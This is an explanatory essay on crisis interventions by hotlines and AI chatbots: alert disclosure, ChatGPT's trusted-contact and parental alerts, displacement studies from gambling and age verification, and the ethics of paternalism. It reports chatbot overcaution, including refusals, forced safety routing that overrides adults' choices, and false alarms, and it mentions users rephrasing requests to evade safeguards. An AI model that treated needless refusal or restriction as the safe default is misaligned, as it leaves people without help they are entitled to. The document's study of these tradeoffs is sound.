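The main reasons to tell people that help is coming are to keep their trust and to prepare them. A person who has been told is less likely to be shocked by a knock on the door, and the counsellor can stay on the line until then. One counsellor described a caller who killed themselves when the responders arrived. The counsellor blamed the rule against warning callers and called it a betrayal of trust. Another said the hardest part of the job was sending help against people's wishes without telling them.

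Telling callers about an alert can also distress them. One counsellor had seen callers become anxious, hang up or, once or twice, get angry. Another said callers often became very upset, especially if they had had a traumatic experience with the police.

Around the time of the survey, Vibrant introduced training that recommends generally telling callers that help is coming, so that they can prepare for the visit, unless this would make them likely to act before it arrives. The rule addresses both concerns, but it depends on the counsellor guessing correctly how a stranger will react.

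The survey can't show which policy works better, because the respondents were volunteers who reported their own impressions rather than what happened to callers. A death that followed silence is a serious warning, but nobody counted the deaths or hang-ups that followed disclosure. The 17 counsellors whose centres expected openness were happier with their centre's approach to interventions than the 15 whose centres expected silence. That could be because they valued honesty, or because the more open centres also sent help against people's wishes less often. Vibrant could learn more by introducing its training at different centres in random order, then comparing how many callers hang up, come to harm or call again.

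### What people hold back

Warning people about the limits of confidentiality before they say anything avoids surprising them later, but it may also make them say less. In a 1997 randomised trial, Ford and colleagues tested this by playing 562 Californian high school students one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor, who either promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

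Of the students who heard the complete promise, 72% said they would go back to such a doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard about exceptions and 53% of those who heard nothing. Explaining the limits therefore left students less willing to return than an absolute promise did, but no less willing than silence did, and it may have made them more willing. Across the two groups that heard a promise, 47% were willing to disclose sensitive information, against 39% of the group that heard none. The students were asked about an imaginary visit, so their answers show intentions rather than what they would tell a real doctor.

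Fear of being hospitalized seems to stop some adults from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 people who had hidden such thoughts from a therapist why they had done so. About 70% cited practical consequences, mainly being hospitalized against their will, and many believed that admitting even mild thoughts could lead to this. Everyone in the study had concealed suicidal thoughts, so the study doesn't measure how common concealment is. But if people are partly afraid because they overestimate the risk of being hospitalized, therapists and crisis lines could reduce that fear by explaining when they would and wouldn't intervene.

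Hotline users told Leigh and colleagues that they made similar calculations. One called the safety questions a "gate" and feared being coerced if they didn't pass through it correctly. Another had lived with suicidal thoughts for years and called hotlines to keep them from becoming dangerous, but found that the word "suicide" put some counsellors on alert. Some people had stopped calling. A strict rule can therefore deter callers who are trying to stay safe.

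### How ChatGPT alerts other people

ChatGPT has separate alert systems for adults and teenagers. An adult can name one trusted contact, and a parent can link their account to a teenager's. The table shows the rules in late 2026, taken from OpenAI's help page on trusted contacts and its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| | Adult's trusted contact | Teenager's parent or guardian |
|---|---|---|
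| Setting it up | The user invites the contact, who has a week to accept | Either side sends an invitation and the other accepts; alerts are then on by default |
| Reasons for an alert | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | Serious concern about self-harm, signs of disordered eating, or a ban for conversations about violence |
| Warning to the user | Always, before staff review the conversation | None described |
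| Content of the alert | The general reason, with advice on checking in | The type of concern, with sources of support where available |
| Way out | The user or the contact can end the arrangement | Either side can unlink the accounts, but the parent hears about it if the teenager does |

Like trusted contacts, parents don't receive a transcript. Staff also review concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before alerting a parent, but bans for violence may follow a different process.

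When it launched the system, OpenAI accepted in *Introducing parental controls* that some alerts to parents would be false alarms, but argued that it was "better to act and alert a parent" than to say nothing. The company was also working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals about chatbot users to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline for comparison. The announcement was about violence and weapons, so most of the referrals probably concerned threats to other people. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the company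 can tell whether any concerned users who were a danger only to themselves.

Anthropic also reports some users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two voluntary reports within six weeks, one of them about a user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. According to Brinsa, Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports. Someone deciding what to tell Claude therefore has less information than a caller who asks a 988 counsellor about the police, since counsellors are supposed to answer that question truthfully.

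### Uptake and early reactions

OpenAI told NPR that its trusted contacts feature had "good adoption", but gave no numbers. NPR's reporter had never seen ChatGPT mention the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who opened a new account didn't hear about it either. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode, it first suggested that she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI said that the feature didn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts.

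If most people learn about the feature this way, they learn about it at a bad time, because someone in the middle of a crisis would have to choose a person, send an invitation and wait for a reply. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with people from their peer support groups, who were having suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt. Participants liked the idea of choosing a trusted contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they already had experience asking others for help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never talked about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up, because seriously suicidal people often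 believe they are a burden.

These opinions about a feature don't show how people react to an actual alert. OpenAI's descriptions of the two systems give no figures on how many alerts it sends, how many are mistaken, or what recipients do next. Researchers could start by asking users and contacts, a week after an alert, whether they had talked, whether the user was glad of it, and whether the user still confided in ChatGPT.

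### A contact chosen beforehand and one imposed

Alerting a chosen contact has the advantage that the user agreed to the help, which the experience of those 17 hotline users suggests may be important. But this agreement is weaker than a caller's consent, because the user gives it when calm and may no longer want the alert when it is sent. Whether the earlier choice should outweigh the later one is an ethical question that surveys can't settle.

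Choosing a contact also lets people avoid alerting the wrong person. An adult whose problems are with her boyfriend, like one respondent in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, could name a cousin instead, or nobody. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, and may have been telling ChatGPT about difficulties at home. 988 Lifeline warns that a police visit can put LGBTQ teenagers at risk if they haven't come out to their parents. An alert from ChatGPT reveals much less than a police visit, but a frightened parent may demand to know what the conversation was about.

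Teenagers have some say over parent alerts, since they have to accept the link with a parent and can later break it. But they have little real choice if their parents make the link a condition of having a phone. The parent is also told when the link is broken, which makes it harder for a teenager to leave quietly and may start an argument when the teenager only wanted some privacy.

A system that alerts only a contact the user has chosen misses everyone who hasn't chosen one, including people who have never heard of the feature, don't want to burden anyone, or have nobody to name. Alerts that don't require opting in can reach some of them. An opt-in system may work well for those who join, but it does little to protect the most isolated users.

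False alarms also do less harm when they go to a friend. In the earlier invented example, human review left 286 alarms, 30% of them correct. If each alarm sent a message to a trusted contact, about 200 people who were in no danger would get a call or a visit from someone they had picked. That could be embarrassing, but it's far better than 200 visits from the police. ChatGPT's sample message to contacts also says that its systems may have misread the conversation, which gives the friend a reason to ask before assuming the worst.

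However, alerting a friend can't replace calling an ambulance. OpenAI aims to review cases in under an hour, which is too slow for someone who has already taken an overdose, and the contact may then be asleep or at work. OpenAI tells contacts that they aren't solely responsible for the person's safety and should call emergency services if they fear immediate danger. This advice is sensible, but following it can still lead to a police visit that the user never agreed to.

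Warning the user first is easier for ChatGPT than for a crisis line, because the immediate consequence is a message from a friend. The user can explain things to the friend before OpenAI contacts them. But the warning also shows what kind of remark triggered it, so the user can remove the contact in the settings or choose their words more carefully next time.

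## Evasion, concealment and moving to another service

Users who know which remark sets off an alert can avoid repeating it. They can also rephrase a request or take it to another service. In each case, the company may record fewer alerts, just as it would if the users had recovered. There is little direct evidence on how often chatbot users do this, but researchers have measured similar behaviour among people who use restricted hashtags, pornography sites and gambling sites.

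### What a company's own figures miss

Rephrasing leaves the most evidence, because both versions of the request are in the log. But if the software doesn't recognise the second version as risky, the company will record a successful refusal followed by an ordinary chat. This record may be accurate, since some users are only clearing up a misunderstanding. To find out, someone has to read a sample of these conversations and judge whether the second request was dangerous.

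People who hide a problem may keep chatting every day, so the company sees loyal users and fewer alerts. One clinician told Tang and colleagues that her clients stopped confiding in her after she reported their suicidal intent. She said a therapist can hope to repair the relationship, perhaps in a way an AI couldn't. Another professional suggested that chatbots check in after a referral and ask whom the user had called, because people don't like to disappoint someone they feel close to. This might prompt some calls, but the same reluctance also gives people a reason to lie. An anonymous survey by outside researchers would better reveal what users hold back.

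When people leave, the company sees only that they stopped writing. After refusals from ChatGPT, U6 switched to Gemini and said "at least it could guide me somehow", though it couldn't go as deep as she wanted. Others may have no alternative. U1, who uses chatbots partly to manage a disability, said that losing ChatGPT wouldn't fill her social calendar and "would just mean I was more alone and more sad".

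### Instagram's restricted hashtags

Instagram has blocked searches for some hashtags that promote eating disorders and put warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and her colleagues at Georgia Tech studied the results using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users had replaced the restricted tags with altered spellings, which grew more elaborate over time. The communities that used these spellings had 15–30% more participation and support for eating disorders. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), their members also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide in posts more often than the wider community did.

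The university's headline also said that banning words "makes it worse", but the comparison can't show that. People who keep up with changing spellings are probably the most committed members, and they might have posted the same things under the old tags. The restrictions could have put off everyone else, leaving a smaller and more troubled group that looks worse on average. To tell whether the bans did harm, researchers would need to know how much of this material people would have posted and seen without the bans.

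Some people who evade a restriction are trying to get better. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) counted 636 uses of ten evasive tags in its TikTok sample, at least 337 of them in posts that also carried a general recovery tag. A few users may have added the recovery tag as cover, but it seems unlikely that most did. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) warns that very strict moderation of eating-disorder communities can silence personal accounts and remove vital support. For people describing their recovery, the restriction was a mistake, and altering the spelling let them keep talking.

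Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and putting links to help on the page that opens. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. Users would have less reason to invent new spellings, and the company could still find the people it wanted to reach.

### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial share of pornography to verify that visitors are adults. By January 2026, 25 American states had active age-verification laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Pornhub, one of the two largest pornography sites, checked ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly all the other states that passed such laws. The other, XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

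In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used this difference to look for displacement in Google search data. They used states without a law to estimate how searches in the other states would have changed without one. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than expected, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else, were 23.6% higher.

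Roughly a third of the searches that Pornhub lost after the law reappeared at XVideos. The first two percentages are similar in size, but Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches. Out of every 100 searches for either site before the law, about 75 were for Pornhub and 25 for XVideos. After the law, there were about 37 for each, or 74 in total.

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), the published version, concludes that overall consumption likely fell. That seems right, but the true fall may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. The two sites have only about 40% of the market, and people may have moved to others. A VPN can also make a search appear to come from another state, so some people who disappeared from their own state's figures may still have been searching for Pornhub.

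The VPN result is also less certain than the others. The researchers repeated their analysis in hundreds of different ways, and VPN searches rose in 81% of the results, while their other three findings held up in at least 98%. More than half of the extra VPN searches came in the first month, possibly because news coverage made people curious for a while. The decline doesn't show that people stopped using VPNs, since nobody needs to keep searching for one once they have it.

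Google's figures don't show anyone's age, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. If most of the people who moved were adults who didn't want to show identification, the laws may have protected many children. The Phoenix Center, a think tank that ran a similar analysis, suspects the opposite, because it considers minors especially adept at using VPNs. It also points out that some VPNs, especially free ones, carry privacy and security risks. A teenager who used one of these to reach the same site would be slightly worse off than before.

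Louisiana's results suggest that an age check can drive away about as many people as a complete block. Adults there could still use Pornhub by proving their age through a system that told the site only that they were over 18. Yet searches for the site fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, compared with 34 points across all the states studied, most of which Pornhub had blocked completely. The inconvenience, or distrust of the system's privacy, seems to have put people off.

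### Gamblers who reach a limit

Gambling limits are closer to protective interventions in chatbots because they are meant to protect adults from their own behaviour. In 2021, Germany limited deposits with online gambling operators to €1,000 a month. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, combined a survey of 1,000 customers of a slots website with their deposit records. In the survey, 605 customers said they had reached the limit, and 42% of them said they had carried on gambling.

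The records showed that only 76 of the 1,000 had ever deposited €1,000 in a month. Most of the others had probably reached a lower limit they had to set when they registered. The 42% is also less alarming given where people said they went. Of the 253 people who carried on, 51 said they had used other websites that followed German rules, 48 had used websites that didn't, and 15 had gambled in person. More than half of the 253 named none of these. So only 8% of those who reported reaching a limit said they had moved to a less protected website.

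However, the survey probably missed some displacement because the operator questioned customers who had just logged in, which excluded anyone who had left for good.

Auer and Griffiths contrast their result with an earlier survey in Norway, where only 10% of the players who had reached a loss limit said they had gone elsewhere. Norway has a state monopoly on online gambling, while German players could choose among several compliant operators, each with its own €1,000 limit at the time. The difference may be due to Norwegian players having fewer alternatives, but the Norwegian operator also sells lottery tickets and sports bets, which may attract less determined gamblers than slots do.

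In Germany, the people who carried on had been depositing and betting more than those who stopped. This is a serious drawback of the limit, because the people most likely to leave its protection were probably among those who most needed it.

People sometimes get around a block they requested themselves. Since January 2019, Swedes have been able to block themselves from every licensed gambling operator in the country for between one month and a year (*Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*). In the survey reported in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, 38% of those who had done this had gambled anyway. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* reports that, among patients at a Swedish clinic, the most common way around the block was to use an unlicensed website, and that those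 who gambled despite the block more often had other psychiatric conditions.

In *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, people who had excluded themselves from gambling wanted the block to cover unlicensed websites as well. They had chosen the block themselves, so reactance is a poor explanation for any evasion. A chatbot user who gets round a safeguard late at night may likewise be glad the next morning that the safeguard exists, so evasion alone doesn't show that someone rejects the protection.

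### Following people across services

A gambling operator's own records can make an intervention look successful even if customers have moved elsewhere. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* describes a randomised trial in which Norway's state operator, Norsk Tipping, contacted some of its heaviest spenders. Over the next year, the expected cost of customers' bets fell by 30% among those the company telephoned, 13% among those it wrote to and 7% among those it did not contact. Because the assignment was random, the phone calls very probably caused the larger fall. But the figures cover only bets placed with Norsk Tipping, so a customer who moved to a foreign website would look the same as one who stopped gambling.

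Protective limits don't explain every bet on a foreign website. *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* cites a survey of 347 Australians who had bet with offshore operators, in which only 13.8% named the absence of betting limits or account restrictions as an advantage. Many people also gamble in both the domestic and offshore markets. *Uncertainties in measuring offshore gambling* found no standard way to measure the offshore market in the Nordic countries, so anyone with a stake in the debate can produce their own estimate.

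The most direct way to study movement between services is to follow the same people from one to another. *The bookie doesn't love you back* uses bank records from 1,000 British gamblers, which show their deposits and withdrawals with every licensed operator over a year. Bank records would be little help in studying free chatbots. Researchers could instead pay volunteers to share their conversations from several chatbots, although people with something to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

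### Weighing help against displacement

An intervention does more good than harm if the number of people it helps, times the average benefit, exceeds the number it drives elsewhere, times the average added harm. The following invented figures show how much this balance depends on where those people go.

Suppose 10,000 users are at real risk, and 4% of them, or 400 people, would seriously harm themselves in the next month if the chatbot did nothing. The chatbot then starts showing a strict crisis message, which leads 500 users to get help. That halves their risk to 2% and so protects 10 people. But another 1,500 users leave because of the message, and the other 8,000 are unaffected.

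| Service the 1,500 move to | Their risk there | Number of them who harm themselves | Total among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 3% | 45 | 375 |
| Equally safe | 4% | 60 | 390 |
| Slightly less safe | 4.4% | 66 | 396 |
| Much less safe | 6% | 90 | 420 |

The message does good in the first three cases and harm in the last. The good and harm balance when moving to another service raises the risk to those who leave by two-thirds of a percentage point. Such a small increase is enough to cancel the benefit because three people leave for every one the message helps.

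The company would see the same result in all four cases. Of the 8,500 people who stay, 330 harm themselves, so the number among its users appears to fall from 400 to 330. Most of that drop comes from losing 1,500 at-risk users, 60 of whom would have harmed themselves anyway. The company could report a fall of more than a sixth even if the total number of people harmed, including those who left, went up.

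For chatbots, the risk in each row is unknown, but services clearly differ. Companion apps, for example, refer users with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line far less often than general-purpose chatbots do. Moving from ChatGPT to Gemini, as U6 did, may therefore change the risk little, while moving to a companion app could be more dangerous. Referral rates are only a rough guide to safety, since few people seem to use the referrals.

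The number of people whom interventions drive to other services is easy to overestimate, because people who send risky messages often leave early whatever the chatbot replies, as seen in Kireyev's chat logs. Many of those who do leave because of an intervention will also have been flagged by mistake. If a crime novelist moves to another chatbot, the company loses a customer, but the novelist is probably no worse off.

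However, the average added harm is easy to underestimate if the people who leave are at higher risk than those who stay, as the gambling studies suggest they might be. The calculation should also include people who stay and hide their problem. If 1,000 of the 8,000 unaffected users began concealing their suicidal thoughts, and this raised their risk by half a percentage point, five more people would harm themselves, which would cancel half the benefit of the message.

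### Why an intervention can work even if people can leave

Most people in these studies didn't obviously go elsewhere. About two-thirds of the searches that Pornhub lost did not reappear at its main rival, and 58% of the German gamblers who said they had reached a limit did not report carrying on. Switching chatbots may also take more effort than switching pornography sites, at least for someone who has confided in one chatbot for months and would have to start again with another. But a user with a single dangerous question can ask another chatbot within seconds.

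Delay can protect people even if they could eventually get round the safeguard. A suicidal crisis or an urge to gamble may pass while someone is looking for another service. The Swedes who excluded themselves described the block as a respite from the stress of gambling, although it did not cover unlicensed websites. A very short delay may not be enough. Norsk Tipping has made online customers stop for 90 seconds after about an hour of continuous play, according to *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*. That gives them time to reconsider, but also time to open another website. Delay can also do harm if the chatbot was calming the person down.

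Common standards would leave people fewer services to switch to when one steps in. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* contrasts Germany's deposit limit, which is designed to apply across all licensed operators, with a Belgian limit of €200 a week that applies to each website separately. A gambler in Belgium who reaches the limit on one website can deposit more on another. California's rule that companion chatbots must refer suicidal users to help is also a common standard, though chatbots still differ in how persistently they do so.

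A common standard can't cover every service. Sweden's system includes all licensed operators, but people still gamble on unlicensed websites. Some AI models run on a person's own computer, where no company can show a crisis message. Trying to block the remaining workarounds can also harm other people. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that age checks tempt lawmakers to ban VPNs, which many employees need to connect to their employers' systems.

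The services that remain outside a common standard are likely to be the least safe. A standard could therefore mean that fewer people leave but those who do face more harm on average. In the invented example, suppose the standard cut the number who leave from 1,500 to 300, but all 300 went to the much less safe service. The move would lead six more people to harm themselves, fewer than the 10 protected by the message, so the intervention would still do more good than harm. But the company would have no record of those six people.

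## Protection against the user's own choice

An intervention can save more people than it harms and still wrong somebody, such as a clear-headed adult whose decision a company has overruled. Philosophers use the term "paternalism" for interfering with someone for their own good. The modern argument about it goes back to 1859.

### From Mill to soft paternalism

In 1859 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill published *On Liberty*, which argues that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Under this harm principle, friends may warn or plead with a man who is about to ruin himself, but the decision is his. Mill did not extend the principle to children.

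In his essay *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that interference usually does more harm than good. This creates only a presumption against paternalism, because some interference will do good. The second, stronger argument is that choosing for oneself is valuable in itself, even if the choice is poor. But this argument also allows some paternalism. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, for example, because that would destroy their freedom to choose.

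Mill also imagined someone about to walk across a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn them in time, a bystander may hold them back to find out whether they know about the danger. The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into soft paternalism, the view that others may step in when a choice is not fully voluntary but must respect one that is. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop a person who knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway.

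Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that someone acts paternalistically if they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy without that person's consent, and do so only because they believe it will benefit that person.

Showing a crisis number while the chat continues as before hardly meets the first condition, because it takes nothing away from the user. Sending the police to someone's home clearly meets it. A refusal is harder to classify. In Dworkin's example, a father doesn't trust one child with money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no claim to the money, so it is doubtful that the father interfered with anyone's liberty. Likewise, nobody has an obvious right to a chatbot's help with every request, though someone who pays for a particular model and relies on it every day has some claim. Silent interventions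 can also be paternalistic. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to as paternalistic, and people can't consent to something they don't know about.

### Four users

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she will take an overdose tonight and asks how many pills she needs. A man writes that he is sick of being alive, but he has no plan and wants to vent. A novelist asks how her main character might kill himself. A 14-year-old boy says he has been cutting himself and begs the chatbot not to tell anyone.

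| User | Mill | Soft paternalism | Hard paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in acute crisis | Persuasion, and a brief stop to check that she understands the danger | Also sending help while her judgement seems impaired | Sending help even if her choice is clear and informed |
| Man venting | Offers of help that he can ignore | The same, unless he turns out to be in danger | Little more, since he plans nothing dangerous |
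| Novelist | No limits for her own good | Withholding exact methods, to protect impaired users who give the same reason | The same, to protect anyone who might use them |
| Boy of 14 | Whatever benefits him | Whatever benefits him | Whatever benefits him |

Soft paternalists can accept a company's refusal to let its chatbot tell the woman how many pills to take, however clearly she is thinking. They would have to let a determined person cross the bridge, but respecting a choice doesn't oblige anyone to assist with it. Their disagreement with hard paternalists is about sending an ambulance or the police, which would physically stop her.

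The man has made no dangerous choice to override, so ending the conversation would only take away what he came for. However, someone in real danger might write the same words.

The chatbot withholds the exact method from the novelist because some people who say they are novelists aren't, not because of a judgement about her. Dworkin calls paternalism impure when it restricts more people than it protects, as this refusal does. The question is then how much she loses. Her readers don't need to know the dose to believe in the scene. She would lose much more if the chatbot refused to write about suicide or interrupted every chapter with a crisis number.

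Mill's presumption against interference is reversed for children, so a critic of an intervention would have to explain why the boy should be left alone. Still, not every intervention is good for him, since an alert to a violent father could put him in more danger. The theories give little guidance on a capable 17-year-old or on a user whose age the chatbot can only guess.

### Judging capacity from text

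Soft paternalism depends on knowing whether a choice is voluntary. Clinicians approach this by assessing a patient's capacity, including the ability to understand the relevant facts, apply them to their own situation, weigh the options and communicate a choice. Clinicians presume an adult has capacity unless there is reason to doubt it. They judge each decision separately, since someone may be able to decide whom to talk to but not whether to refuse emergency treatment.

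The crisis classifiers described earlier estimate danger, not the person's capacity to make the decision. A terminally ill man who calmly plans his death might have full capacity and still get a high score, while someone in a manic episode who is about to give away their savings might lack capacity and trigger no alarm.

Chat also hides much of what a clinician would notice, such as slurred speech or agitation. A chatbot can ask questions, but people can answer fluently without thinking clearly, and blunt or disorganised answers may just be how someone writes.

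A bystander who stops someone at an unsafe bridge lets go once they know that the person understands the danger. A chatbot can rarely be sure of that, so a company that waits for certainty may treat a user as impaired indefinitely. It would then be practising hard paternalism while defending it as soft paternalism. Restrictions that expire unless a new warning sign appears would reduce this problem, though they would sometimes expire too early.

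### Reasons for stepping in

Impaired judgement is the most common justification. The 988 Lifeline argues that extreme distress can narrow a person's thinking and that suicidal people are often ambivalent, which is a good reason to doubt a decision made during a crisis. But the argument becomes circular if the company treats the wish to die, or a refusal of help, as sufficient proof of impairment, because then nobody who wanted to die or refused help could show that they were competent. Impaired judgement also doesn't justify overriding the man who is venting, since wanting to complain to a machine isn't irrational.

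Another argument for intervening is that death is irreversible, while a delay is not. If a company wrongly withholds a suicide method for one night, the user loses little. But this argument supports only interventions that can be undone. Telling a parent a child's secret cannot be undone, and a frightening police visit may put someone off asking for help for years.

Mistakes also seem to do little harm when each one is only an unnecessary banner. If a banner helped one in 20 of the at-risk people who saw it (an invented figure), then at the earlier rate of about 21 false alarms for each correct one, it would needlessly interrupt about 420 people for each person it helped. That still seems acceptable, but only if the same people aren't interrupted repeatedly.

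Finally, people may later be glad that someone stopped them. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether a person's judgement is mistaken by a standard within their own outlook, including that of their "true" or "ideal" self, or only by someone else's standard. Intervening upholds the values of the woman in crisis if she has always loved her life, but stopping the terminally ill man imposes someone else's values on him if his plan fits beliefs he has held for decades. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation might know more about a user's values than a crisis counsellor.

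The prediction that a user will later be grateful is easy to abuse, though. U2 came to think that ChatGPT had been right to refuse him, but the five hotline users who received an emergency response without agreeing to it apparently all found it very unhelpful. We also can't ask people who died because nobody intervened what they would have wanted.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes a version that doesn't depend on each person's thanks. Since anyone can become depressed, we might all agree in advance to interventions that check whether a suicidal person is ill and try to treat them, as long as they are short. But people probably wouldn't all agree to the same intervention. Someone with good reason to fear the police might accept a call from a friend but reject a visit from officers.

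### Objections

The complaint that safeguards treat adults like children is partly about how the AI replies. U5 felt infantilised by advice he already knew, and a better-informed reply might have avoided this. The complaint is stronger when the system removes an option. The paying users who wanted to switch off ChatGPT's safety router were adults who had chosen a model, and OpenAI overrode their choice without establishing that they couldn't choose for themselves.

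Disabled and neurodivergent people may bear more of the burden, because their ordinary messages may set off more false alarms and they may lose more when the chatbot changes. One user told OpenAI that people like them wanted to "unmask" in chat, according to The Decoder, meaning to stop hiding autistic or similar traits in order to seem normal. Someone who unmasks may write more intensely or bluntly, which could trigger a classifier by mistake. The complaints alone can't establish how large the difference in false alarms is, but companies could check by comparing rates among volunteers from different groups.

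If restrictions do burden some users more than others, that weakens the argument that they are acceptable because the burden is small. A restriction that takes up a minute for most users could take up much of the day for U1, who saves her energy by giving tasks to a chatbot. A low average burden wouldn't make this fair to her. Exempting whole groups would be a poor solution because some of their members are at risk. Asking what a user means, and remembering the answer, would help more.

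Another objection is that some users can't get the care the chatbot refers them to. A company might have its chatbot stop discussing a user's despair on the grounds that a therapist would do it better, but a user who has no therapist and can't afford one may then have nobody to talk to. The chatbot has reason to mention better care where it exists, but it is justified in withdrawing only if it is making things worse.

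The last objection is that companies are protecting themselves. Under Dworkin's third condition, an intervention made to avoid a lawsuit isn't paternalism, so arguments about the user's good can't justify it on their own. Mixed motives are normal, and a hospital that fears lawsuits may still give good care. But fear of lawsuits can influence how a company designs the intervention. A company worried mainly about liability would want a record that it displayed the right phone number, whether or not anyone called.

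Some proposals would strengthen this incentive. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* suggested a legal defence for operators that took reasonable steps to disclose that their service is AI, stop it from claiming to be human, and refer suicidal users to crisis services. The defence had exceptions, but it would have rewarded operators for having a procedure, whether or not it helped. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are also trying to write the rules to exempt some key products.

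### Whether openness is enough

Telling the user about an intervention makes it easier to defend, because the user can correct a mistake, complain or look elsewhere. But a user who has been told about an intervention hasn't necessarily agreed to it. A police visit is forced on the user even if the counsellor announces it, so a company still needs a good reason to intervene.

A company can disclose its general policy or each intervention. OpenAI announced its routing policy but not the individual switches. Publishing the policy lets journalists and regulators criticise it, while a notice in the chat lets the affected person respond. Publishing the policy seems the minimum for any intervention, since a company probably shouldn't have a rule it can't defend openly.

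Individual notices matter most when the system withholds something or tells another person. A chatbot that only speaks more gently hides nothing the user needs, just as a doctor doesn't announce a softer tone of voice. Openness is usually worth it even if it makes a mild intervention slightly less effective. The experiments on disclosed defaults suggest that the loss would be small, and users who later discover a secret can lose trust in everything else the company does.

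Silence is easiest to defend when a warning could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. A crisis counsellor, for example, may reasonably fear that a caller who is told help is coming will act before it arrives. Even then, the service should have explained publicly that it sometimes sends help unannounced, and it should tell the person afterwards. It also shouldn't lie. Kantian philosophers object to lying and force as the main instruments of paternalism, because both bypass a person's reasoning. If the caller asks whether anyone is coming, answering "no" is therefore worse than staying silent.

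This defence rarely applies to chatbots. The woman who asks about pills will notice that the chatbot hasn't given her a number, so hiding the refusal achieves little. The case for concealment is stronger when the user may be a danger to someone else, but that case falls under Mill's harm principle and doesn't need a paternalist defence.

### Agreeing in advance

A company could also ask users for consent while they are calm. Explaining the chatbot's limits at the start, as people interviewed by Tang and colleagues suggested, would give users a fair chance to decide what to disclose. But their consent is weak if refusing means they can't use the chatbot.

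Settings give users more control. They could name a preferred crisis service, ask the chatbot to check that it has understood them before making a referral, or mark a project as fiction. A person in crisis could choose the fiction setting to get information about methods of self-harm, so the setting could allow dark scenes but still exclude exact instructions, which would suit most novelists.

Users could also be allowed to tighten a safeguard immediately but have to wait a day to loosen it. Swedish gamblers accept a similar commitment when they exclude themselves from gambling for at least a month. The one-day delay would protect people from a decision they make in a bad moment, but it would also inconvenience people who had merely set the safeguard too high.

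Psychiatric advance directives are the closest medical equivalent. While well, a person writes down which treatments they would accept or refuse if mental illness left them unable to decide, and may name someone to decide for them. Many people who want a directive never complete one, and emergency staff may not know that a patient has one. Clinicians can sometimes override a directive. Someone must judge when the person can no longer decide, and a patient may angrily reject the treatment they requested months earlier. Some directives include a "Ulysses clause", which asks others to ignore such protests.

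A chatbot could easily find a directive stored in the user's account, but other companies' chatbots wouldn't see it. Deciding when the directive applies would also be harder for a chatbot than for a hospital. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature avoids this problem by letting the user remove the contact at any time, but this means the feature can fail at the moment the user set it up for. A one-day delay on removal might be a fair compromise if the user had chosen it and could still immediately remove a contact who became a threat.

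### What American law requires

By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a stronger response when the signs are repeated or severe.

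California's *Companion chatbots* law (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 243, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators may not let these chatbots talk to users of any age without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details online.

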